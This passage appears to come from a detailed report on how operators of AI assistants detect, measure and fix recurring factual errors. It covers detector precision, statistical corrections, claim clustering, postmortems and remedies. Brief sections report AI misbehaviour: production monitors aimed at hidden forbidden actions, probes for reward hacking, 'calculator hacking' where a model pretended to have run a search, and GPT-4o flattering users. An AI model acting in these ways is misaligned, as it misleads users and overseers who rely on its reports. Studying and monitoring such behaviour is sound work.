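| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

The score is the same whether 5% or 95% of the answers are false. If the operator flags anything above 0.5, the detector catches the error that reaches 3,500 people and misses the one that reaches 9,500. Lowering the threshold to catch the more widespread error would also flag every question the model answers correctly 95% of the time. When everyone gets the same answer, no threshold can separate a false answer from a correct one.

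A good overall test score can hide a detector's poor performance on self-consistent errors. Averaged over the tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on the others. If self-consistent errors are 20% of all errors, the combined AUROC is about 0.80. If a better model makes far fewer of the other errors, so that self-consistent errors rise to 60% of the total, the combined AUROC falls to about 0.63 and the detector becomes much less useful. Weighting each error by the number of people who receive it would lower the score further.

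These experiments tested detectors on small models from 2024, so the exact AUROCs may not hold for current models, but the underlying problem probably remains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few tasks every time, though perhaps with different wrong answers. Current models may also have internal signals that the small ones lacked, but these studies can't show that.

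*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several kinds of detector and found that none was best on every test. For errors that come from wrong knowledge, it recommends checking the answer against external evidence as the most direct method. For example, a search for the air-safety rules can expose a false answer about power banks even if the assistant gives it to every customer. Searching works less well for misconceptions that are common on the web, because it may return the same mistake that the model learned.

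## How can an operator check millions of answers a day?

Most answers from a good assistant are true, so a detector that rarely flags a true answer can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day and 2% of them are false. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 16,000 of the 20,000 false answers, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 true ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, is about 25% (16,000 of 65,000).

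If the assistant improves until only 0.2% of its answers are false, the same detector does much worse:

| | 2% of answers false | 0.2% of answers false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| True answers flagged | 49,000 | 49,900 |
| Precision | 25% | 3% |

To reach 50% precision at the lower error rate with the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.16%.

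At the 2% error rate, blocking every flagged answer would withhold about three true answers for each false one. This is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than three times as much harm as a missing true one. At the 0.2% rate, a false answer would have to do more than 31 times as much harm, which might be true of drug doses but not of film trivia. Warnings inconvenience users less than blocking does, but when three in four appear on true answers, people have good reason to ignore them. Logging doesn't affect users, so an operator can log answers with fairly low suspicion scores and block only those with the highest scores.

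*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for AI errors, recommends that operators set the threshold separately for each deployment, according to how serious false alarms are compared with misses, and record the reasons for their choice.

A precision figure from a test may not apply to live traffic. In a test where half the answers are false, the example detector would have a precision of 94%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that an automatic system for flagging unsupported claims had a precision of 87% on a representative sample, but its precision for individual types of prompt changed on a sample with more hard cases. Even the 87% measures agreement between machines, because another language model supplied the reference labels.

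### Checking in stages

An operator can check every answer with a detector that needs little compute, check the answers that look suspicious with one that needs more, and have people read a few of the rest. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes such a system for banks. If a model gives a company's quarterly profit as $3.7 billion, then as $4.1 billion when the question is reworded, the contradiction triggers a stricter check.

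Recent prices show how much this can save. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade each other's answers to exam questions and calculated the cost at October 10, 2026 prices. Their results imply that GPT-5.5 cost very roughly $0.0015 per short judgment, without web search. At that price, the 60 model calls in the earlier example, where a 20-claim answer was checked against the web, would cost $0.09, plus search fees.

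Checking a million such answers this way would cost $90,000 a day. Checking only the 65,000 that a nearly free first detector flagged would cost $5,850. If the web check flags 90% of the false answers it receives and 10% of the true ones, it will flag 14,400 false answers and 4,900 true ones, raising precision from 25% to 75%. If people review 500 of these at $2 each, the daily total is $6,850.

Checking every answer would catch 3,600 more false answers, at about $23 each in extra model calls. It would also flag 98,000 true answers, so the first stage improves precision as well as saving money. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same true answers, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

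The 4,000 false answers that the first detector misses never reach the web check. Many could be self-consistent errors, especially if the first detector relies on the model's confidence. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on an exam with images, and all were overconfident. The best-calibrated model's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the worst model's by nearly 60.

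The operator should therefore also send a random sample of unflagged answers to the web check. Checking 10,000 a day would cost another $900. About 43 of them would be false, and the check would find around 38. Finding so few would not protect many users directly, but the operator can use them to learn what kinds of error the cheap detector misses.

Rewriting flagged answers involves a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for GPT-4 in Microsoft's service. The longer one fixed 66% of the hallucinations and used an average of 587 tokens per answer. The shorter one fixed 45% and used 130, and the researchers considered it the better compromise between quality, speed and cost.

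### Estimating the true error rate

In the example, the detector flags 6.5% of answers, but only 2% are false. An operator who knows the detector's recall and false-positive rate can correct for the difference. If *e* is the true error rate, then

flagged share = recall × *e* + false-positive rate × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

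where specificity, the share of true answers that the detector passes, is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Here, *e* is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to graders and calculate how uncertain the result is. Suppose a grader flags a share *p* of *n* random answers. People have also checked *m*₁ false answers to measure its recall *r*, and *m*₀ true ones to measure its specificity *s*. The variance of the corrected error rate is then approximately

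[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *e*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *e*)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate.

If the operator grades 10,000 answers and knows *r* and *s* exactly, the interval is about 1.4% to 2.6%. If it has estimated *r* and *s* from 200 false and 1,000 true answers, the interval widens to 0.1% to 3.9%. Grading all million answers would hardly narrow this wider interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate.

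Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini served as the grader, estimating how often people preferred each of six older models. The researchers used 10% of the human votes to measure the grader's mistakes and kept the rest for testing. The grader's raw results were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the right value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for an error rate near 2%.

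The human labels might be more useful without the grader. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than having people check the same number of random answers. If half of all answers are false, the grader must correctly judge about 85% of the true answers and 85% of the false ones. By the same formula, it must correctly judge more than 98% of each if only 2% of answers are false. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

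Choi and colleagues found much the same with newer models. They had eight models grade one another, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Using the grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on a text exam, and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the grader would have quadrupled the number of human labels an operator needed. Of the six pairs that needed fewer labels, the best was GPT-5.5 grading an old Llama model, which would save money if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five, the break-even price per label ranged from $0.34 to $21.55.

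These comparisons favor the graders, because they assume the operator can easily find enough false answers for people to label. At a 2% error rate, finding 200 false answers by random checking requires reading about 10,000 answers.

### Adding a small human-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference combines human checks with a grader in a different way. People check a small random sample, while the grader checks both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

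human error rate + *λ* × (flagged share in large sample − flagged share in small sample)

Suppose people find 40 false answers among 2,000, or 2%. The grader flags 7% of the same 2,000 but only 6.5% of another 100,000, which suggests the small sample contained slightly more errors than usual. In the original method, *λ* is 1, so the estimate falls to 1.5%. A tuned version sets *λ* to minimize the variance of the estimate. For the example detector, *λ* is about 0.24, and the estimate is about 1.9%.

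Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, even the original method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their variance formulas give these results for 2,000 human-checked answers and 100,000 graded ones:

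| Method | 95% margin around a 2% error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | ±1.0 |
| Human checks alone | ±0.61 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±0.56 |

Grading 100,000 answers therefore improves the estimate only about as much as 430 more human checks would. This may still be good value if each grading costs a fraction of a cent.

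But the tuned method needs recent human checks. If the operator uses last month's and the error rate has since doubled to 4%, the grader now flags 8% of answers instead of 6.5%. The tuned estimate rises only to about 2.4%, and the original estimate to 3.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 4%, because it depends only on the grader's recall and specificity, which haven't changed in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. An operator watching for a sudden rise in errors might therefore use both methods and investigate if they disagree.

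### How a correction can mislead

The correction fails if the detector's recall changes. Suppose recall is 80% on last month's errors but 30% on errors about battery safety. New errors on that subject raise the error rate from 2% to 4%. The detector flags 7% of answers, and the correction converts this to an estimated error rate of 2.7%, so the operator misses most of the increase.

Estimating recall and specificity separately for each subject would help, but each subject would then need enough human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to several product catalogs. For a catalog of films, the estimate of specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

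A grader can also be better at judging one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same recall and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

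The grader was especially poor at judging Gemma's answers. Recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the rates. Fiedler recommends publishing these measures with their confidence intervals and making weaker claims when they are poor. Because the grader's accuracy can differ between models, operators should measure it again after each model update.

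The most misleading case is a grader that makes the same mistake as the assistant. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 daily false answers repeat one falsehood that the grader always accepts, and the grader catches 80% of the others. The corrected estimate of the error rate is then about 1.5%, while the true rate is 2%. The operator learns of the falsehood from a customer and fixes it, which lowers the true rate to 1.5%. But the grader now flags all 5,000 of the new, true answers as false, so the estimate rises to 2.1% and the fix appears to have made the assistant worse.

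A random sample of 2,000 answers checked by people would contain this falsehood about ten times, but only checkers who look up the facts can be expected to notice it. People miss errors too. Wang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed about a summary. The annotators were wrong in 11, ten of them because they had missed a hallucination, and GPT-4 was wrong in nine, five of them because it had missed one. Twenty cases are too few to show whether people or GPT-4 are more accurate, but they do show that human labels can be wrong.

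### Which answers to check

Checking a random sample of answers is the simplest way to estimate the overall error rate, and it can reveal errors that nobody has thought to look for. But the sample contains few answers on rare subjects and can easily miss a falsehood that reaches hundreds of people. If 500 of a million answers repeat one falsehood, a random sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

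Sampling more answers on high-stakes subjects lets an operator estimate the error rates for those subjects more precisely. Suppose 1% of questions are about medicine and 10% of the answers to them are false. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains about ten medical ones, too few to estimate their error rate. If the operator instead checks 500 medical answers and 500 others, it can estimate the medical error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points.

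The combined sample will have an error rate of about 5.5%, so to estimate the overall rate the operator must weight each group's rate by its share of traffic: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%. This estimate has a margin of ±0.9 points, compared with ±0.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. The operator also has to decide in advance which subjects are risky, so errors on a subject that seemed harmless get little attention.

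Choi and colleagues measured how much error uneven sampling adds to an accuracy estimate. They grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to group size. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8. Grouping answers by confidence can therefore make sampling slightly more efficient even when the confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the operator doesn't oversample the small groups.

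User complaints cost little to collect and can reveal errors that the operator's graders mark as correct. But they can't show how common errors are, because people complain only about mistakes they notice and care about. Suppose 500 customers are told the wrong return period and 1% complain, while 20,000 are told a popular misconception about batteries and 0.01% complain. The operator gets five complaints about the first error and two about the second, although the second reached 40 times as many people. Complaints can also rise after a news story about the assistant, even if errors haven't become more common.

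### Privacy

People can't check an answer without reading at least part of a conversation, which might mention an illness or a dispute with an employer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and it protects health data more strictly. Some business customers also have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their conversations.

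Removing names and other details before review reduces the risk to users, but it can make an answer impossible to check. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a customer may still return headphones if the software has deleted the purchase date.

Restricting which conversations reviewers may read can also bias the estimate. Suppose reviewers have access to 70% of conversations and find that 2% of the answers are false. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if all the unread answers are true, to 31.4%, if all are false. Choi and colleagues derive such bounds for any partly checked set of answers. The extremes are implausible, but the overall rate could easily differ from 2% if, for example, people with medical questions are more likely to refuse review.

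An automatic grader can check all conversations as they happen and keep only counts. If it flags similar shares of the conversations that people can read and those they can't, the error rates are probably similar too. This is weaker evidence than human review, because the grader may catch a different share of the errors in each group, and nobody can check this in the group people can't read. People can properly check a smaller sample of answers from users who agree to review, but those users may not be typical.

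### What operators run on live traffic

Microsoft's document-checking service looks for hallucinations. Wang and colleagues send copies of live traffic through different versions of the service and have GPT-4 compare the results. This lets them test a change without showing its output to customers, but any hallucination that GPT-4 misses will go uncounted in every version.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It is developing them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read only the written text less useful.

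These monitors target misaligned behavior, such as attacks on computer systems or attempts to hide forbidden actions, and Lindsey doesn't present them as a check for factual errors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Monitors like these could easily miss a wrong return period, because a model can state one without hiding anything or breaking any rule.

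Monitoring can also cover factual mistakes. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes among the things that people or systems overseeing an AI may need to detect. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how well they work.

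## How can an operator find and stop an error that keeps recurring?

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day and 20,000 of them are false. An update corrects 4,000 scattered errors, but the assistant now wrongly tells 4,000 people a day that they can pack power banks in checked suitcases. The error rate is still 2%. If the update had corrected nothing, the rate would have risen only to 2.4%, and reviewers who check 2,000 random answers a day could easily miss the change, because their estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. To find the power-bank error, the operator has to count how many people receive each falsehood.

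### Counting claims

An operator could do this in five steps:

1. Software splits each answer into claims that make sense on their own. "Yes, it can go in your suitcase" becomes "Passengers may pack power banks in checked luggage". Claims about one customer, such as a delivery date, drop out.
2. It groups claims that have the same meaning. Ten million claims form about 50 trillion pairs, too many to compare, so the software first uses embeddings to collect similar claims and then tests which of those imply each other. Embeddings alone aren't enough, because "returns within 14 days" and "returns within 30 days" look alike to them.
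3. It counts the different users who received each claim, since one person's coding agent might ask the same question 500 times.
4. It compares this count with the usual one, allowing for how many people asked. If luggage questions double before a holiday, true claims about luggage will double too.
5. A person or a grader checks the claim once against a reliable source, here the air-safety rules.

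At $2 per human check, reviewing all 4,000 power-bank answers would cost $8,000, but checking the claim they share would cost $2. The method also suits self-consistent errors, because repetition makes their group larger and easier to find, even though it lowers their semantic entropy to zero.

A large group of answers isn't necessarily false. For example, the assistant also tells thousands of people that Paris is the capital of France. If the grader makes the same mistake as the assistant, it will approve the whole group at once, so it makes sense to spend some of the savings on people who look up the facts.

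The fourth step can't find a false answer that the assistant has repeated since launch, because the count never rises. The operator should also check the largest groups that have not grown, starting with subjects such as medicine.

### Clio and later systems

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, also called Clio, for grouping conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built it to learn how people use its assistant, Claude. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into groups, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and finally a model removes any description that still contains private information.

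In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would have cost about $490. Grouping individual claims would cost more, because one answer can contain many.

The published examples of Clio's use concern users' requests, especially misuse. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation. An operator looking for recurring errors would have to group the assistant's claims instead, which requires a finer distinction than Clio's test covered.

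Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each group, they compared how often the classifiers flagged a conversation with how concerning another model rated it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and some of the disagreements revealed classifier errors, such as wrongly flagging combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. An operator could compare a hallucination detector that uses little compute with a web check in the same way. If the web check rejects most of a group that the detector passes, the group probably contains a recurring error that the detector misses.

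Clio's privacy rules would hide some errors. They treat information about a 15-person business as private, so a false accusation against a small shop might never reach an analyst. Clio also discards groups below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example. With that minimum and a 1% sample, a falsehood would typically need to occur in about 5,000 conversations before Clio kept its group. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and lets a few authorized employees trace results to accounts, but it doesn't automatically act against an account just because its chats appear in a group.

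*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system built by Google researchers, offers a stricter guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^*ε* (about 2.7 if *ε* is 1), plus a small allowance *δ*. Urania adds random noise to the group sizes, skips groups that then look too small, and writes each summary using only keywords from a fixed list, which has about 200 entries in some versions. From such a summary, an operator might learn that many people are asking about batteries and luggage, but probably not what the assistant told them. Urania could help an operator choose subjects to investigate, but it is poorly suited to finding a specific falsehood.

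*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) groups the logs of AI agents and describes five faults that this exposed in real use. In one, a search tool reported "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks anyway, so no single log looked wrong. In another, a revoked access token caused login failures in many unrelated tasks. These cases are anecdotes and don't show how many faults the grouping missed.

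Taxi can also search the logs for exact text, which takes very little computing and works well for an invented package name. To find a falsehood that appears in many wordings, it needs a model to judge meaning, and models make mistakes when they sort errors. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found that simply asking a model to group error reports worked for strong models and small collections but failed on larger ones. A cumulative method was more reliable, though it still occasionally merged or split groups that a person had made. If software splits a falsehood that reached 90 people into three groups of 30, each group falls below a minimum of 50.

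A large group of apparent errors can also mean that the reference used to check the answers is wrong. Dar had four agents judge 2,737 possible security flaws in software. By the benchmark's labels, all four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, and when Dar looked at the code, much of it did seem exploitable, as the agents had said, so the labels may be wrong. If thousands of answers contradict the shop's policy page, the shop should check the page as well as the assistant.

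### Small samples and false alarms

Grouping every answer may be too expensive, but a sample can miss errors that matter. In a 1% sample, an error that the assistant repeats 1,000 times appears about ten times, while one that it repeats 50 times has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of not appearing at all. If the assistant repeats the error 50 times every day, a week of samples has a 97% chance of including it at least once and an 87% chance of including it at least twice. The operator needs at least two appearances to notice the repetition, and by then 350 people may have received the false answer.

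Alarms for unusual growth have the opposite problem. Suppose a group normally appears twice a day in the sample, and its appearances are independent. The number per day then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of ten or more is

1 − Σ e^(−2) 2^*k*/*k*!, summed over *k* from 0 to 9

which is about 5 in 100,000. That seems negligible, but an operator who watches 10,000 such groups will get a false alarm about every two days. With a million groups, there would be about 46 a day.

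Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real increases:

| Appearances needed for an alarm | False alarms from 10,000 groups | Chance of noticing a rise from two a day to ten on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One every two days | 54% |
| 12 | One every 73 days | 30% |

One false alarm every two days adds little work if somebody can check the claim in a few minutes. But real questions come in bursts, such as after a news story or a courier strike, so there will be more false alarms than calculated here.

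### Tests, reports and failed requests

An operator can also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions before and after each release. Each question should be asked several times, because an error that appears in 35% of answers will be missed 65% of the time if the question is asked once, but about 1% of the time if it is asked ten times (0.65^10). The set should include questions that test for errors the operator has already fixed, in several wordings, because a later update can bring those errors back. The user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) are one such set.

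Taxi turns past faults into permanent checks. In Dar's design, a check must reject old examples that the team knows are bad before it runs on new logs. If it fails to reject them, the software reports that the check is broken. Without this step, a faulty check could pass everything for months.

A fixed set of questions covers only what someone thought to include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid this limit by reusing real ChatGPT conversations. They keep a conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

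The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. When the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. The simulation would also have revealed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In these cases, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between the test system and the real product. They also warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

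For factual errors, an operator could compare the old and new models' claims and check only those that differ. In the earlier example of an update that corrected five falsehoods and introduced three, this would find all eight changes. It would miss the five other falsehoods that both versions share.

An operator can also find recurring errors without a detector, through user reports and failed requests. When a programmer tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry records a "not found" error. A sudden rise in requests for one missing name could mean that an assistant has started to recommend it, but a typo in a popular tutorial or the name of a company's private package could produce the same pattern. The electronics shop could similarly watch for visits to missing pages on its website or attempts to use discount codes it never issued.

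These logs are sensitive because an attacker could use them to choose which invented names to register. Once someone registers a name, requests for it succeed and the "not found" errors stop, even if assistants still recommend it. The logs also reveal only falsehoods that lead people to request something. They would not reveal, for example, a false claim that power banks can go in a checked suitcase.

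### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three faults that affected some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The faults mainly lowered the answers' general quality, and Anthropic doesn't describe them as a source of factual errors, but recurring falsehoods would be hard to find for the same reasons.

The first fault began on August 5, when software sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Claude Code is the company's coding tool.

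Even a small share of bad answers can reach many frequent users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. In this case, the errors were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

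The second and third faults began on August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a bug in software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token before the system drew one. A fault like that could cause factual errors. In the headphones example, the correct "14" has a probability of 60% and the false "30" has 35%. If "14" is removed, the probability of "30" rises to 35/40, or 87.5%, even though the model and the correct policy page haven't changed.

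Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and, on September 4, began to fix the first fault, which had appeared 30 days earlier. On September 12, it announced that it had identified the causes of all three faults, according to its status notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

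Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. Results varied too much from run to run, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

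Separating results by server type could have helped. Suppose answers are normally wrong 2% of the time, but 10% of the time on the wrong servers. If those servers handle 0.8% of requests, the overall error rate rises only to about 2.06%, but comparing the servers shows a fivefold difference.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar wave of complaints to three product changes made between March 4 and April 16, 2026. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The company says it was able to identify the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

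### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on where the error comes from, but the fastest one may be worth using first. If a false answer reaches 1,000 people a day, it will reach about 83 more during a two-hour fix and 30,000 more during a month-long one. The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except for the two examples from OpenAI and Apple.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects and gaps |
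|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Can worsen other answers |
| Correct a source | Minutes for the operator's own page | Leaves copies elsewhere |
| Clear a cache | Minutes | The error returns if its cause remains |
| Block an answer | Hours | Blocks some true answers and misses new wordings |
| Roll back an update | About a day at OpenAI in 2025 | Brings back errors that the update had fixed |
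| Suspend a feature | About a month after the BBC's complaint to Apple | Removes the correct answers too |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Can introduce new errors on any subject |

OpenAI used two of these remedies in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users too much. The fault was mainly one of tone, but the case shows how long the remedies took. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and realized by Sunday that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Before the release, offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to block a release.

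New instructions can have unexpected effects. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. But together with other changes, the instruction made Claude worse at coding, and one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. An operator who adds "Never say that returns are open for 30 days" should also test questions about warranties and exchanges.

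Rolling back an update helps only if that update caused the error. In the earlier example, the rollback would remove three new falsehoods but bring back five old ones.

The shop should correct the policy page first, then clear the cache, and then look for the old return period in customers' saved memories. If it clears the cache before correcting the page, the assistant may cache the wrong answer again when the next customer asks. These steps don't remove false pages on other websites, which can remain after the fix.

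Blocking works best when the error has a fixed form. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested simple filters on models writing specialized code. For one small Qwen model, three filters caught 51.7% of the errors, and a single filter that rejected three nonexistent commands caught 35%. False claims are harder to filter, since a block on "30 days" would also stop the correct answer "You have 14 days, down from 30" but miss the false answer "You have a month".

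Blocking a whole subject removes correct answers along with false ones. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a chatbot, launched on September 29, that at first contradicted some of Donald Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days, it had stopped answering certain political questions for reasons that are unclear, and users lost accurate answers.

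Apple's AI summarized news alerts on iPhones, and one summary falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The summaries appeared to come from the news organizations' own apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained in December 2024, but Apple didn't reply until January, when it promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps later that month.

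Suspending the news summaries was a drastic remedy for a few known errors, and readers lost the accurate summaries too. But each news alert is new, so Apple couldn't have prevented the next error by blocking the last one. Apple made the change in a test version of its software, so people with older versions may have kept receiving the summaries for a while.

Retraining can change the probabilities that cause a self-consistent error, but it changes other probabilities too, so the operator has to repeat all its tests. A temporary instruction can protect users in the meantime.

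A few correct answers don't prove that a fix worked. An operator needs about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers still contain the falsehood (0.99^300 is about 5%). The operator should vary the wording of the question and bypass the cache, which could otherwise return the same correct answer 300 times.

### Do operators tell the people who got the false answer?

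Companies often publish notices after a well-known failure. Anthropic used its status page and engineering blog, and after the problems in spring 2026 it also reset usage limits for all subscribers. Cursor's cofounder corrected the invented rule on Reddit. OpenAI announced its rollback in a post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and probably few of them read the company's website.

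In their accounts, none of the companies mentions messaging the users who had received bad answers. A user who asks once about a return period and never comes back has little reason to read a status page, and a general notice about "quality" wouldn't tell them which answer was wrong.

An operator that has counted the recipients of a falsehood could also email them or show them a correction at the start of their next session, if it kept a link between claims and accounts. For the 12,000 people in an earlier example who were given the wrong cancellation deadline, a message before the real deadline could prevent most of the $120,000 loss. But keeping that link weakens privacy, and Clio's ordinary results omit it by design. The operator may also be unable to reach someone who saw a false answer in a search engine without logging in. Some operators may worry that a correction will lead to claims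 for compensation.

### What must operators report?

The main AI laws don't require companies to report ordinary false answers. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false answer about a return period doesn't qualify, even if 100,000 people receive it. A false answer that contributes to a death might qualify, but most general chatbots don't count as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as screening job applicants.

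The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, but it doesn't include telling them that an earlier answer was wrong.

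The amendments also change who supervises some assistants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It will also receive reports of serious incidents. ChatGPT is in the first group, but the electronics shop's assistant isn't, because the shop uses another company's model.

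Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. Neither law was written to address everyday factual errors.

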